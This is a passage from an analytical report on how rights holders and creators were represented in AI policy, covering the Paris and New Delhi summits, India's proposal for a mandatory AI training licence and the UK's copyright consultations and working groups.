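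The slogan is firmer than the charter, particularly on authorisation. In the statement, the organisations declared that AI could not be ethical without rights holders' permission, which would rule out an opt-out. In the charter, they only asked developers to look for the owner's wishes and respect them. A developer who searched diligently and found no objection might feel free to copy the work. The burden would at least fall on the developer, whereas an ordinary opt-out places it on the owner. UK Music had called in 2023 for permission to be required in every case, but a coalition of 38 organisations, from cinemas to scientific publishers, may have had to settle for something looser.

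The charter also leaves out the subjects on which the coalition's members disagree, such as how a record label should share a licence fee with its musicians. It doesn't mention jobs either, although one signatory, UNI MEI, represents technicians as well as artists.

The signatories listed several international texts before their principles to show that governments had already accepted the basic idea. The list includes the OECD's recommendation on AI, a UN General Assembly text of March 2024 and several documents from the G7's Hiroshima process. The quoted passages support respect for intellectual property, but in mild terms. The UN text encourages safeguards "where appropriate and relevant". In September 2024 the G7 culture ministers strongly encouraged developers to respect copyright and to manage the quality of their data, which "could include transparency". None of the quoted passages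 mentions licences, payment or sanctions, so on those three points the signatories were asking governments for something new, even though they wrote that they "reaffirm" their principles.

### The wording of the declaration

The six main priorities in the official declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), do not include intellectual property. They do include employment, which governments followed up with a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In a later paragraph on governance, the governments underline "the need for a global reflection" on a long list of subjects, from safety to gender equality, ending with "protection of consumers and of intellectual property rights". The words "copyright" and "culture" do not appear in the text. The declaration calls for transparent AI, but not for developers to disclose their training data.

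Szczepanski concluded that the declaration added nothing to the Hiroshima process. The table compares the declaration with the Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, as quoted in the charter.

| | Hiroshima code of conduct | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Organisations developing advanced AI | Nobody in particular |
| What they should do | Implement "appropriate safeguards" to respect intellectual property | Take part in a "global reflection" |
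| Copyright | Names "copyright-protected content" | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Covered by "data input measures" | Not mentioned |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Non-binding |

Her verdict on the substance is, if anything, too kind. A publisher could quote the Hiroshima code to a developer and ask what safeguards the company had in place, but a reflection gives publishers nothing similar to ask about, especially when it has no timetable and nobody in charge. The Paris governments acknowledged the Hiroshima process among existing initiatives but did not adopt its wording on copyright.

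The Hiroshima code was a G7 text, but China and many other governments outside the G7 endorsed the phrase on intellectual property in the Paris declaration. That could help a publisher who wants to raise the subject in Beijing. However, the United States, a G7 member, did not endorse the Paris text, and many of the developers that rights holders most wanted to reach are American.

The charter cannot have produced even these few words on intellectual property, because they were in the draft declaration before the charter came out on 7 February. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a version dated 30 January with the same phrase. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the EU's governments had unanimously agreed to endorse the declaration by the evening of 6 February. The draft in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence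 for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, also has the phrase. The sentence after it differs from the final version, so the paragraph may still have been open to changes, but the words on intellectual property stayed the same.

The draft was not changed to match the request, so the charter did not influence the agreed text, though earlier lobbying might have. By the end of January, the sector and the culture ministry had been pressing the Élysée for months, and someone put intellectual property on the list. Without an earlier draft, it is impossible to know whether their lobbying led to this or whether an official included it along with consumers and gender equality.

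News publishers may have missed out on a more practical gain. Transformer also describes a leaked plan, first reported by Politico, for a foundation whose projects would include a "global media trust", through which media outlets could negotiate collectively with AI companies. The declaration doesn't mention the trust, which could have greatly helped small newspapers that had no lawyers to spare for such negotiations.

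Publishers' groups welcomed parts of the result but wanted more. In *IPA statement following AI Summit* (2025), José Borghino of the International Publishers Association welcomed the acknowledgement of intellectual property but wanted it to become "a core tenet" of future work. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, told members that French colleagues had given her a "mixed read-out", according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers See Mixed Messages in Paris AI Summit* (2025). She praised an "excellent session" on copyright but regretted that the declaration neither made intellectual property a priority nor referred to the charter. She added that the most pressing questions for American publishers were still mostly before US courts.

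### Who endorsed it, and who did not

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, such as the 64 signatories in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, probably because they include later additions or international organisations.

The copy of the declaration titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) has a longer list of endorsers. It includes organisations as well as governments, among them the European consumer federation BEUC, the AI company Hugging Face and a Latin American internet association, but no creative-industry body. The declaration mentions consumers and intellectual property together, yet only consumers had their own organisation among the endorsers. Publishers and collecting societies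 may not have been asked, or they may not have wanted to endorse a sentence with so little substance.

Britain and the United States did not sign the summit declaration, and neither gave intellectual property as a reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the country would sign only what was in its "national interest", Reuters reported. According to HRD, the British government complained more specifically that the text had too little practical content on global governance. The American government gave no immediate explanation. Before the summit, Transformer had expected it to object to the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Either government could privately have disliked the reference to intellectual property, but that would have been an odd reason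 to refuse, because even a government that favours a broad exception for AI training can agree to reflect on intellectual property.

### The view from Creative Commons

Creative Commons was invited as an official participant and given a place on a panel, which is what most of the 38 organisations were asking for. It is a non-profit that favours open access to culture and provides free licences that let creators share their work with the public on standard terms. Even so, a place on a panel could secure little. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025) reports that civil society groups did not "hold the pen" on the declaration and were not in the room where leaders negotiated.

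On culture, Creative Commons had nearly the opposite worry from the charter's signatories. Some creators had begun to choose more restrictive licences, or to stop sharing their work, to regain control over its use as training data. Creative Commons considered this a mistake and warned against a shift from its CC BY licence, which allows any reuse with credit, to CC BY-NC-ND, which forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. It wanted governments to pay for high-quality, openly licensed datasets, and it offered to help the owners of large open collections state their preferences about reuse. The charter's signatories also wanted developers to respect creators' wishes, but they expected those wishes to lead to a contract and a payment.

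The declaration supported openness much more than copyright. The governments made open AI models part of their guiding principles, listed "open" AI among their priorities and launched a platform to support digital public goods. Creative Commons noticed that speakers often used the phrases "open source" and "public interest", though it found much of the talk vague. It had no more access to the drafting than the publishers did, so its presence is unlikely to explain why openness received more support. France had chosen public interest AI as one of its five themes and had been recruiting partners for the platform since the previous summer.

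### Talks after the summit

Rights holders' gains after the summit came from the French government. To mark World Book and Copyright Day in April 2025, Dati and the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, launched talks between generative AI developers and rights holders from culture and the media. The talks followed from the consultation Dati had announced at the cultural weekend, and the Ministère de la Culture's *Lancement d'une concertation entre les développeurs de modèles d'IA générative* (2025) presents them as a continuation of the dialogue begun at the summit. Unlike the round table, the talks brought together the developers and the people whose work they used.

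Rights holders and AI developers met in five plenary sessions and forty bilateral ones. The Ministère de la Culture reported afterwards that the two sides understood each other better, but that there were still too few licensing deals to ensure fair payment. It blamed this partly on a broad reading of the text and data mining exception, which gave developers less reason to sign contracts, and concluded that the state could legitimately consider stepping in. In June 2026 authors' societies from around the world met in Paris and signed another declaration on AI (GEMA, *Landmark declaration signed live on stage at the CISAC General Assembly*). They were still asking for transparency, consent and remuneration.

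## Who represented creators at the New Delhi summit of 2026?

Film studios, broadcasters and record labels represented the creative industries in New Delhi, mostly through their trade associations. On the opening day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the summit, shared a stage with the head of the Hollywood studios' association and said he hoped the summit would build some consensus on copyright. The declaration released at the end of the week doesn't mention copyright, creators or culture.

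### Who organised the events and who spoke

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the big American studios, organised the two main events on AI and the creative economy with FICCI, a federation of Indian chambers of commerce. One, a seminar on 13 January, was an official pre-summit event. Its opening session covered training data, ownership, attribution and payment, according to the MPA's *AI Must Expand Creativity While Preserving Trust and Value for Creators* (2026). Blaise Fernandes, president of the Indian record labels' association IMI, said that any AI policy must give the copyright sector a chance to earn money through voluntary licensing. Mira Chatt of IFPI, the labels' international federation, wanted governments to enforce existing copyright law so that rights holders in India could negotiate licences for their music.

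A second session dealt with how companies were already using AI in scripts, music, animation and visual effects. Of the quoted speakers, Pankaj Kumar Mishra, a technology executive at Sony Pictures Networks India, came closest to discussing jobs, warning that AI could become "another round of cost or labour arbitrage".

The second event, with the broadcasting ministry as a partner, took place on 16 February, the summit's opening day. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, held a public conversation with Vaishnaw and called strong copyright frameworks "indispensable" (Motion Picture Association, *At Global Impact Summit, Rivkin Champions Creator-Centered AI Policy*, 2026). In his published remarks, Rivkin didn't ask for any particular rule on AI training, although the Indian government had just finished consulting on a plan to let developers train without permission. A panel of production and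 visual-effects specialists then discussed AI as a working tool.

The broadcasting ministry also had a pavilion, where 51 start-ups showed products for media, games and animation. Press Information Bureau's *Confluence of Government, Start-ups and Creators at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a "Zero-Touch Autonomous Newsroom", multilingual dubbing and voice cloning among the demonstrations. The ministry and the software company Adobe screened five short films made with AI, and the director Shekhar Kapur taught a masterclass on storytelling. Journalists and dubbing actors might have had views on several of these products, but the published programme lists mainly the companies that sell them.

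The table sorts the supporters and speakers named at the three events. It leaves out officials, lawyers, consultants and an advertising executive.

| Group | Seminar, 13 January | Rivkin event, 16 February | Ministry pavilion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios, producers, effects and games companies | MPA, six Indian film and television producers' or trade bodies, Abundantia Entertainment | MPA, Alt.VFX, DNEG, Prismix Studios | Game Developers Association of India, games start-ups |
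| Broadcasters and streaming services | AVIA, IBDF, JioStar, Netflix, Sony Pictures Networks India | JioStar | Pocket FM, Kuku FM |
| Record labels | IFPI, IMI | None named | None named |
| Technology firms | None named | None named | Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Google, Sony Research India, media-technology start-ups |
| Individual creators | None named | Prasoon Joshi, poet and screenwriter | Shekhar Kapur, film director |
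| Performers', writers' or musicians' bodies | None named | None named | None named |

Joshi also chaired the government's film certification board, so even he was not there purely as a writer. India has organisations that could have filled the last row, such as the Screenwriters Association in Mumbai and the Indian Performing Right Society, whose members include composers and lyricists. The lists also name no organisations of book authors, visual artists or journalists, and no book or newspaper publishers. The lists are incomplete, since the MPA mentions further supporters without naming them, but an organiser would normally want to advertise support from a performers' society.

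Creators did speak elsewhere at the summit. The film director Nikkhil Advani joined panellists from Meta and the Mozilla Foundation to discuss consent and fairness in creative AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Press Information Bureau's *Frames of the Future* (2026) describes filmmakers and writers debating what would remain uniquely human in cinema. A director on a panel can describe working with AI, but has no members to consult and can't negotiate for other directors.

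### Vaishnaw's consensus and the declaration

SMEStreet's *AI and Copyright In Focus at India AI Impact Summit* quotes Vaishnaw telling Rivkin's audience that the issues between AI and copyright were "very, very complex", and that "at this summit, we are looking to build some sort of consensus on this". The MPA's account of the conversation quotes his wish to protect human creativity but not his remark about consensus.

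Vaishnaw was well placed to help because he ran both the technology and the broadcasting ministries, whereas Britain had left its summit and its talks with creators to separate departments. But the commerce ministry handles copyright in India, and the organisers did not list it as a partner in the Rivkin event.

He also had little time, because the draft that European governments had received six days earlier already made no reference to copyright. The final text comes closest to the subject in a paragraph on access to AI resources, which promises to support local innovation "while respecting national laws". Those laws include copyright, but a government could endorse the phrase and then abolish its own requirement for permission to use works. The Paris declaration had at least listed intellectual property among the subjects for global reflection, so the New Delhi text offered rights holders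 less.

The copy from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They include the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. A sentence on copyright would therefore have had the support of more governments this time, including that of the country with the most important AI companies.

Fortune reports that leading AI companies also voluntarily promised at the summit to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, partly to help researchers study the effect on jobs, and to test their models better in underrepresented languages. Neither promise commits the companies to telling music publishers which works they used to train their models.

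Vaishnaw may have meant something looser than an agreed text, such as a better understanding between Indian companies. Even then, the subject had a small place in the programme. In *Copyright, conspicuously absent from the AI summit in India*, Szczepanski (2026) counted only one international session that dealt with copyright, and it did so only indirectly.

### India's copyright committee

The Indian government was handling copyright separately from the summit. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, set up an eight-member committee to review copyright law in light of AI. BananaIP's *Government of India Constitutes Committee on AI and Copyright* names the members: two DPIIT officials, one of them the chair; one person from the technology ministry; two from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body; two intellectual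 property lawyers; and a professor.

No member of the body that wrote the copyright proposal came from a studio, label, publisher, collecting society or creators' organisation. The technology industry had a formal place in it, while rights holders had to give their views from outside. They did have some contacts. One of the lawyers, Ameet Datta, also co-chaired FICCI's intellectual property committee and spoke at the January seminar. So did G. R. Raghavender, a former official whose help with the proposal the government acknowledged, according to TaxTMI.

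On 8 December 2025 DPIIT published the committee's working paper, subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) reports that a majority of the committee recommended a mandatory blanket licence. Under this licence, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse, but developers would be required by law to pay. They could not bypass paywalls or other technical protection.

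The committee considered the main alternatives and rejected them all:

- A text and data mining exception for commercial training would leave human creators "powerless to seek compensation".
- An opt-out would disadvantage small creators, who often don't know about it, have little bargaining power and can't detect copying.
- Voluntary licensing would be unworkable because developers would have to negotiate with too many owners.

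A government-appointed committee would set the royalty rates, which owners or developers could challenge in court, as Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reports. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would pay the owners. Owners who belonged to no society could also claim if they registered their works. Developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a model, according to The Hindu, but those already earning money from models would have to pay too.

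Suppose a developer earns ₹10 billion a year from a model that writes songs, and the rate is 1 per cent. (All figures here are invented.) The developer pays ₹100 million to CRCAT, which allots a fifth of it, ₹20 million, to the music societies. If they divide this equally among 500,000 registered songs, each song earns ₹40, and a songwriter with forty songs and no publisher receives ₹1,600. Payments from other developers would add to this, but she can't ask for a higher price or withdraw her songs. If she has forgotten to register ten of them, she loses a quarter of the money. The committee's objection to opt-outs, that small creators may not know what they have to do, also applies to registration.

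Under the proposal, developers would submit summaries of the categories, sources and nature of their training data, which CRCAT would use to divide the money between types of work. The summaries might be enough to decide how much goes to music and how much to news, but the songwriter probably couldn't learn from them whether a developer had used her songs.

### Objections from both sides

Rights holders objected mainly to losing the power to refuse. Broadcasters saw "no demonstrated market failure" that would justify replacing voluntary licences, according to Storyboard18's *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption*. Storyboard18 also reports that news publishers said the decision would be irreversible, because an owner has no practical way to remove an article from a trained model. This is a good argument against rushing, since a later government could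 repeal the law but couldn't easily undo the training.

The broadcasters' argument is weaker for people who own only a few works. A developer has much less reason to negotiate with one photographer than with a company that owns 50,000 hours of television, so a market can work well for large catalogues and hardly exist for everybody else.

The committee's majority voted to recommend royalties, but Nasscom, which had a seat on the committee, formally dissented. It wanted a data mining exception with an opt-out and complained that royalties would amount to a tax on innovation, according to The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). The technology ministry nevertheless supported the committee's model, Storyboard18 reports.

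Some critics spoke for neither industry. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, objected in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that the plan would force creators to let AI developers train on their work. It also pointed out that the plan had no safeguards for personality rights, such as a singer's control over the use of her voice. The group worried about free software too, because programmers who publish code under a "share-alike" licence often care more about reuse on the same terms than about royalties.

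### Delays and a court ruling

DPIIT extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, ten days before the summit. India could hardly have asked other governments to endorse a model that its own industries were still strongly criticizing. But it could have proposed a more general principle, such as fair payment for creators, which its committee already supported.

Progress after the summit was slow. The committee had promised a second paper, on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, within about two months of the first, but it still wasn't ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). That month Vaishnaw promised a separate consultation paper on AI regulation, covering subjects such as safety, deepfakes and skills. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation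 Within A Month* does not list copyright among them. In early December this paper was also late, and the technology ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Meanwhile, a court had weakened the rights holders' position. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, which ANI accuses of training on its articles without permission. The judge, Amit Bansal, found provisionally that the training fell within an existing exception in Indian copyright law. He also wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

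The ruling concerns one case at an early stage and doesn't mean that developers never need a licence. Still, a developer who expects to win in court has less reason to buy one voluntarily. Broadcasters and labels called the mandatory licence a threat in January, but they could see it more favourably by 2027 if the alternative is no payment. The mandatory licence would need an act of parliament, and the government had not reached that stage by December 2026.

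### When companies and creators want different things

Trade associations represent creators fairly well on whether AI developers should pay, but less well on who gives permission and who gets the money.

In May 2026, Indian film and music organisations held roundtables on AI and copyright and asked for consent, voluntary licensing and better enforcement. They defined consent as permission from "rightsholders", according to Film Information's *Creative Industries Unite to Defend Copyright in AI Age* (2026), so if a label owns the recordings, the label gives permission. The singers' society ISAMRA joined in these requests, so at least one Indian performers' organisation was included in this later discussion and was willing to campaign alongside the companies. But at another roundtable that year, with a member of the prime minister's economic council, the participants Asianet Newsable named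 again came from studios, a broadcaster and trade bodies, several of which had also supported the January seminar.

The following month, groups of artists, songwriters and their managers from more than twenty countries published an open letter against the record labels and music publishers. Houghton (2026), in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*, reports that they accused major companies of negotiating AI deals in secret. Some artists with existing contracts had received letters saying the company would include them in AI uses unless they objected. New artists couldn't sign their contracts without accepting broad AI clauses.

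The first practice is an opt-out, which labels and publishers had resisted when AI developers wanted one. A label can reasonably reply that, unlike an AI developer, it already has a contract with the singer. But a contract signed in 1998 is poor evidence that she agreed to let a machine imitate her voice.

The groups wanted active and specific consent from the artist before anyone used her work, voice or likeness. They also wanted artists to be able to refuse without penalty, and to know what percentage of the revenue would go to the artist, the company and the AI developer. These demands would apply even where the label owned the copyright. The three positions would have quite different results for a singer whose label owns her recordings:

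| Position | Who can refuse AI training? | How does the singer get paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian companies' roundtables, May 2026 | The label | Through her contract with the label |
| Artists' groups, June 2026 | The singer | By a fair share that she knows in advance |
| DPIIT committee, December 2025 | Nobody | Through collecting societies, under their rules |

The letter gives only one side of a negotiation, and it doesn't establish how common these contracts are. None of the signatories that Houghton names is Indian, so Indian musicians may have other priorities. A session musician without a famous voice might well prefer the committee's small, regular payment to a right to refuse requests that no developer would ever make. The complaint is still relevant to New Delhi because the major labels work across borders, and IFPI represented them at the seminar. Chatt said there that licensing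 "benefits the whole creative ecosystem". The artists' groups were disputing this in June, and the named speakers in January include no similar organisation that could have questioned her about it.

The studios have mixed interests. Amazon belongs to the MPA through its film business, but it also develops AI models, and its cloud division had a session at the broadcasting ministry's pavilion. JioStar, which supported the January seminar and sent a speaker in February, is a joint venture between Disney and Reliance. Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure during summit week. These companies still have good reasons to defend copyright in their films, but they also stand to gain if AI makes films cheaper to produce, possibly by replacing some screenwriters and editors.

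## How has the British government dealt with creative industries outside the summits?

In September 2023, Paul Scully answered question 199545 by pointing creators to the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which had begun talks between rights holders and AI companies three months earlier. The talks ended in February 2024 without a result. The government has since run a public consultation, held seven roundtables and reported to Parliament. Rights holders took part at every stage, and ministers dropped a policy that most rights holders opposed. But by December 2026, rights holders had not obtained a new law on AI training or a requirement that developers disclose what they copied.

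### The failed voluntary code

In June 2022 the government announced a copyright exception for data mining "for any purpose", with no opt-out for rights holders. It dropped the plan under pressure from the creative industries, and the talks began afterwards. In March 2023 it accepted a recommendation from Sir Patrick Vallance's review of digital technology regulation to clarify how intellectual property law applied to generative AI. The IPO would broker a code of practice. According to *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (UK Government, 2023), the code was meant to make licences for data mining more available while protecting rights holders. If companies did not adopt it voluntarily, ministers might consider legislation.

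The working group first met on 5 June 2023. Complete Music Update's *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved* (2024) lists UK Music, the BPI, the Music Publishers Association and the Council of Music Makers among the group's members, alongside IBM, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI. The Next Web's *UK fails to reach consensus on AI copyright code* (2024) reports that the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times also took part. Getty Images took part too, although it was suing Stability AI at the time.

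The IPO chose the group's members in consultation with industry bodies, aiming for "balanced representation and expertise", and outsiders could not apply. *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright law*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, criticises this procedure. Neither Getty nor Stability AI had responded to the IPO's 2021 public consultation on AI, and the commentary argues that being in a lawsuit should not be enough to qualify a company for a policy group. It was unclear whether any member represented open licences such as those of Creative Commons.

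The group's terms of reference covered copyright, rights in databases and performances, and moral rights, such as an author's right to be credited, according to *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The members were to identify creators' concerns and the barriers developers faced in getting data, suggest ways to deal with both, and set out what each side could expect of the other.

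The members had limited power. The Intellectual Property Office chaired the meetings, and officials from the culture department, the Office for AI and the competition regulator observed. The terms also said that members did not have to endorse the results, either personally or for their organisations. This is normal for technical advice but odd for a voluntary code, which is only useful if companies commit to it.

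The government had expected the code of practice on copyright and AI by the summer of 2023. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament shows that the group asked for more time. On 6 February 2024 the government admitted that it "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice* (2024). The work went back to officials in the science and culture departments.

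Exactly why the talks failed is unclear, because the members met under a rule against revealing who had said what, and the IPO published no agendas or minutes. But the members' public positions make the failure unsurprising. The code was meant to make licences easier to get, and a developer only wants a licence if it believes it needs one. Creative companies insisted that developers always needed one. Many AI companies replied that an existing exception covered their training, or that American law allowed it as fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. A voluntary code couldn't settle that question. Paul Joseph, a lawyer quoted by Complete Music Update, found it "difficult to understand what the code was intended to achieve".

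The threat of legislation probably didn't help much either. Such a threat works if both sides expect the law to be worse for them than a compromise, but the government had not indicated what the law would be. Rights holders had already defeated one exception and developers could still hope for another, so each side could think the law might favour it.

In the same announcement, the government acknowledged that creators wanted assurance about their "autonomy and control over their valuable work", according to Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024). It had nothing specific to offer them yet. The week before, a House of Lords committee had warned that waiting for court test cases could take years.

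### The consultation and the 81 per cent

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 held a public consultation on copyright and AI training from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The consultation was still open when governments met in Paris, so Britain had no settled position on the issue at that summit.

The UK Government's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024), set out four options. The table gives the share of responses that favoured each, using figures from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *AI and Copyright*, an analysis by the London law firm Wiggin.

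| Option | What it would do | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 81% |
| 2 | Create a broad data mining exception | Part of the remaining 6% |
| 3 | Create an exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | 3% |

The government preferred option 3, which was close to European Union law. Creators thought that an opt-out would be impractical and that the exception would reduce the value of their work. AI developers predicted that so many rights holders would opt out that the exception would lose its purpose, and some pointed out that it would still be stricter than the rules in competing countries.

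The figure of 81 per cent covers only the people who chose to respond, and the government reports that most of them expressed the views of rights holders and the creative industries. Many copied or adapted template answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each of these separately. In a hypothetical case, if a photographers' association sent one reply on behalf of its 2,000 members and 500 people submitted the same campaign paragraph, officials would count 501 responses, only one of them from the association. People who copy a template may well fully agree with it, so this is no reason to ignore them, but the result doesn't measure what the public thinks, or what a hospital or engineering firm that uses AI would prefer.

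The reported percentages also depend on how officials counted the responses. Of the 11,520 responses, 10,110 came through the government's online form and 1,410 by email. For most of the multiple-choice questions, officials calculated percentages from the online forms alone. For the choice between the four options, they also tried to record the preferences expressed in the emails. They had not done this for an earlier update, so the two documents give different percentages.

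The line between the two most popular options is also not very clear. Many supporters of option 1 were content with copyright law itself and wanted transparency and better enforcement. It is probably safer to combine the first two rows of the table, which shows that about nine in ten responses preferred no new exception. That finding is less precise than 81 per cent for compulsory licensing, but it is the one that mattered for the government's plan.

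According to Wiggin, more than 90 per cent agreed that developers should disclose the content they train on. But they partly meant different things by disclosure. Creative businesses wanted a legal duty detailed enough for owners to enforce their rights, while technology companies wanted high-level commitments designed by the industry.

The consultation itself may have done rights holders some harm. The Society of Authors told the government that its proposals were creating uncertainty, with "a direct adverse impact on the current market for rightsholders". This is plausible, because a developer who expects a copyright exception to allow free use next year has good reason to delay buying a licence.

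### What the House of Lords obtained

While the consultation was open, a bill about the use of data was going through Parliament. The House of Lords, the unelected upper house, wanted to add copyright provisions to it. The House of Commons refused, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses in a process known as "ping-pong", which Wiggin describes in an earlier article as drawn-out. Both houses normally have to pass a bill in the same form, so the Lords could delay the government but could not make it accept their terms.

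They settled for information. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government three duties, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out:

- an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options (section 135)
- a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI (section 136)
- a progress statement in the meantime (section 137)

A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to act. Ministers could satisfy the Act by telling Parliament that they had not made up their minds, and this is more or less what they did. But the Lords did secure a statutory deadline, whereas the IPO's working group had only a target date, which it missed. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, explains that the government had nine months from 19 June 2025. It published the report on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

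The Act also required the government to address transparency, technical standards, licensing, enforcement and developers' access to data. Creators had been asking for action on several of these for years. Ministers now had to give Parliament a position on each, though they could say they were still considering it.

### The working groups of 2025

On 16 July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, brought the creative and AI sectors together again. Their departments announced "newly formed expert working groups" in the UK Government's *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions*. Kyle promised "a fresh start for creatives and AI developers alike", but Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that earlier working groups had failed to agree.

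This time the UK government published the attendance lists, in *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025). The table shows the number of entries and identifies the trade unions.

| Date | Subject | Chair | Entries | Trade unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | General discussion | Technology and culture secretaries | 18 | None |
| 23 July | General discussion | Ministers | 18 | Equity, Society of Authors |
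| 16 September | General discussion | Ministers | 33 | Bectu, Musicians' Union, National Union of Journalists, Writers' Guild |
| 24 November | Wider protections for creators | Culture department official | 15 | Equity |
| 25 November | Control and technical standards | Culture department's chief scientific adviser | 15 | None |
| 2 December | Information and transparency | Technology department official | 16 | Bectu |
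| 4 December | Licensing | Head of the IPO | 16 | Musicians' Union |

At least six unions attended one or more of the sessions, compared with none at Bletchley Park. Bodies such as the Association of Photographers and the Featured Artists Coalition also attended, so creators did not have to rely on their publishers and labels to speak for them. They met OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The sessions gave them better access to the companies than any of the four summits, and that access is much of what a summit could have offered them.

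Creators did not always have places in the sessions where they most needed them. The session on control covered the technical tools for telling web crawlers whether they may copy a work. Small creators find these particularly hard to use because they often don't run the websites where their work appears. The list for that session includes Warner Music, the Guardian, the Financial Times and the publisher Elsevier, but no organisation of individual writers, artists or performers. A newspaper can have its own engineers block a crawler, so its experience of the tools is likely to be very different from an illustrator's.

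The timetable was also rather strange. In July the press release described the groups as formed. On 5 November the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was still "establishing" them and would publish their terms of reference in due course, according to Parallel Parliament. The four specialised sessions then took place within an eleven-day period. The government published the terms of reference on 15 December, eleven days after the last of those sessions, in a notice also headed *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025). On the same day it published its statutory progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Narayan had said the groups' findings would inform. Participants may have known their terms privately, but they still had very little time to consult their members and return with a considered position.

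In 2023 the IPO had asked for a code, and the talks could fail if members did not agree on one. In 2025 ministers asked the groups only for their views and kept the decision for themselves. This made a second collapse almost impossible, but it also meant that nobody had to compromise. A developer could explain why detailed disclosure was difficult and leave with the same obligations as before.

### The report of March 2026

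The government's main conclusion was that it "no longer" had "a preferred option" after the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected its earlier plan, a copyright exception with an opt-out. Ministers announced the change in a statement to Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), in which they wrote that they had "listened".

This is stronger evidence of influence than anything rights holders achieved at a summit. The government published its preferred policy, received a mass of objections and then withdrew its preference, naming the objections as one of its reasons. It also cited gaps in the evidence and how fast AI was changing, and criticism from developers must have made the policy easier to drop. Still, it is hard to believe that ministers would have abandoned it if the creative industries had been content.

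The British government did not rule out the opt-out, although a House of Lords committee had asked it to less than two weeks earlier and Australia had rejected a data mining exception in October 2025. It said only that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward and that it would consider other approaches. Some respondents had proposed an exception limited to science and research, and Wiggin reports that the government will consider this further.

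Existing law still applies for now, and the exceptions that developers have cited, for temporary copies and non-commercial research, apply only under narrow conditions. Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* reports that the government confirmed in May that developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" unless they could show that an exception covered them.

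The British requirement for a licence gives rights holders less than it appears to, because copyright law applies where the copying happens. The big AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. If a developer copies the songwriter's forty songs onto servers in Virginia, it doesn't need a licence under British law for that copying, even if the finished model then writes songs for customers in Manchester. The songwriter would have to rely on American law, or show that the model brought into Britain is itself an illegal copy.

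Getty Images sued Stability AI, claiming that its Stable Diffusion model was an infringing copy. In 2025 the High Court accepted that a trained model could in principle be one, even if the training took place abroad, but only if it contained the protected works. The court found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. An appeal was pending when the government reported, and ministers decided to leave the question to the courts.

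The economic case for an exception is also weaker if companies choose to train in the United States because of its computing resources, energy costs or investors, since changing British copyright law might not persuade them to move. The government admitted it was uncertain whether reform would bring significant investment. The accompanying impact assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits and identifies where more evidence is needed.

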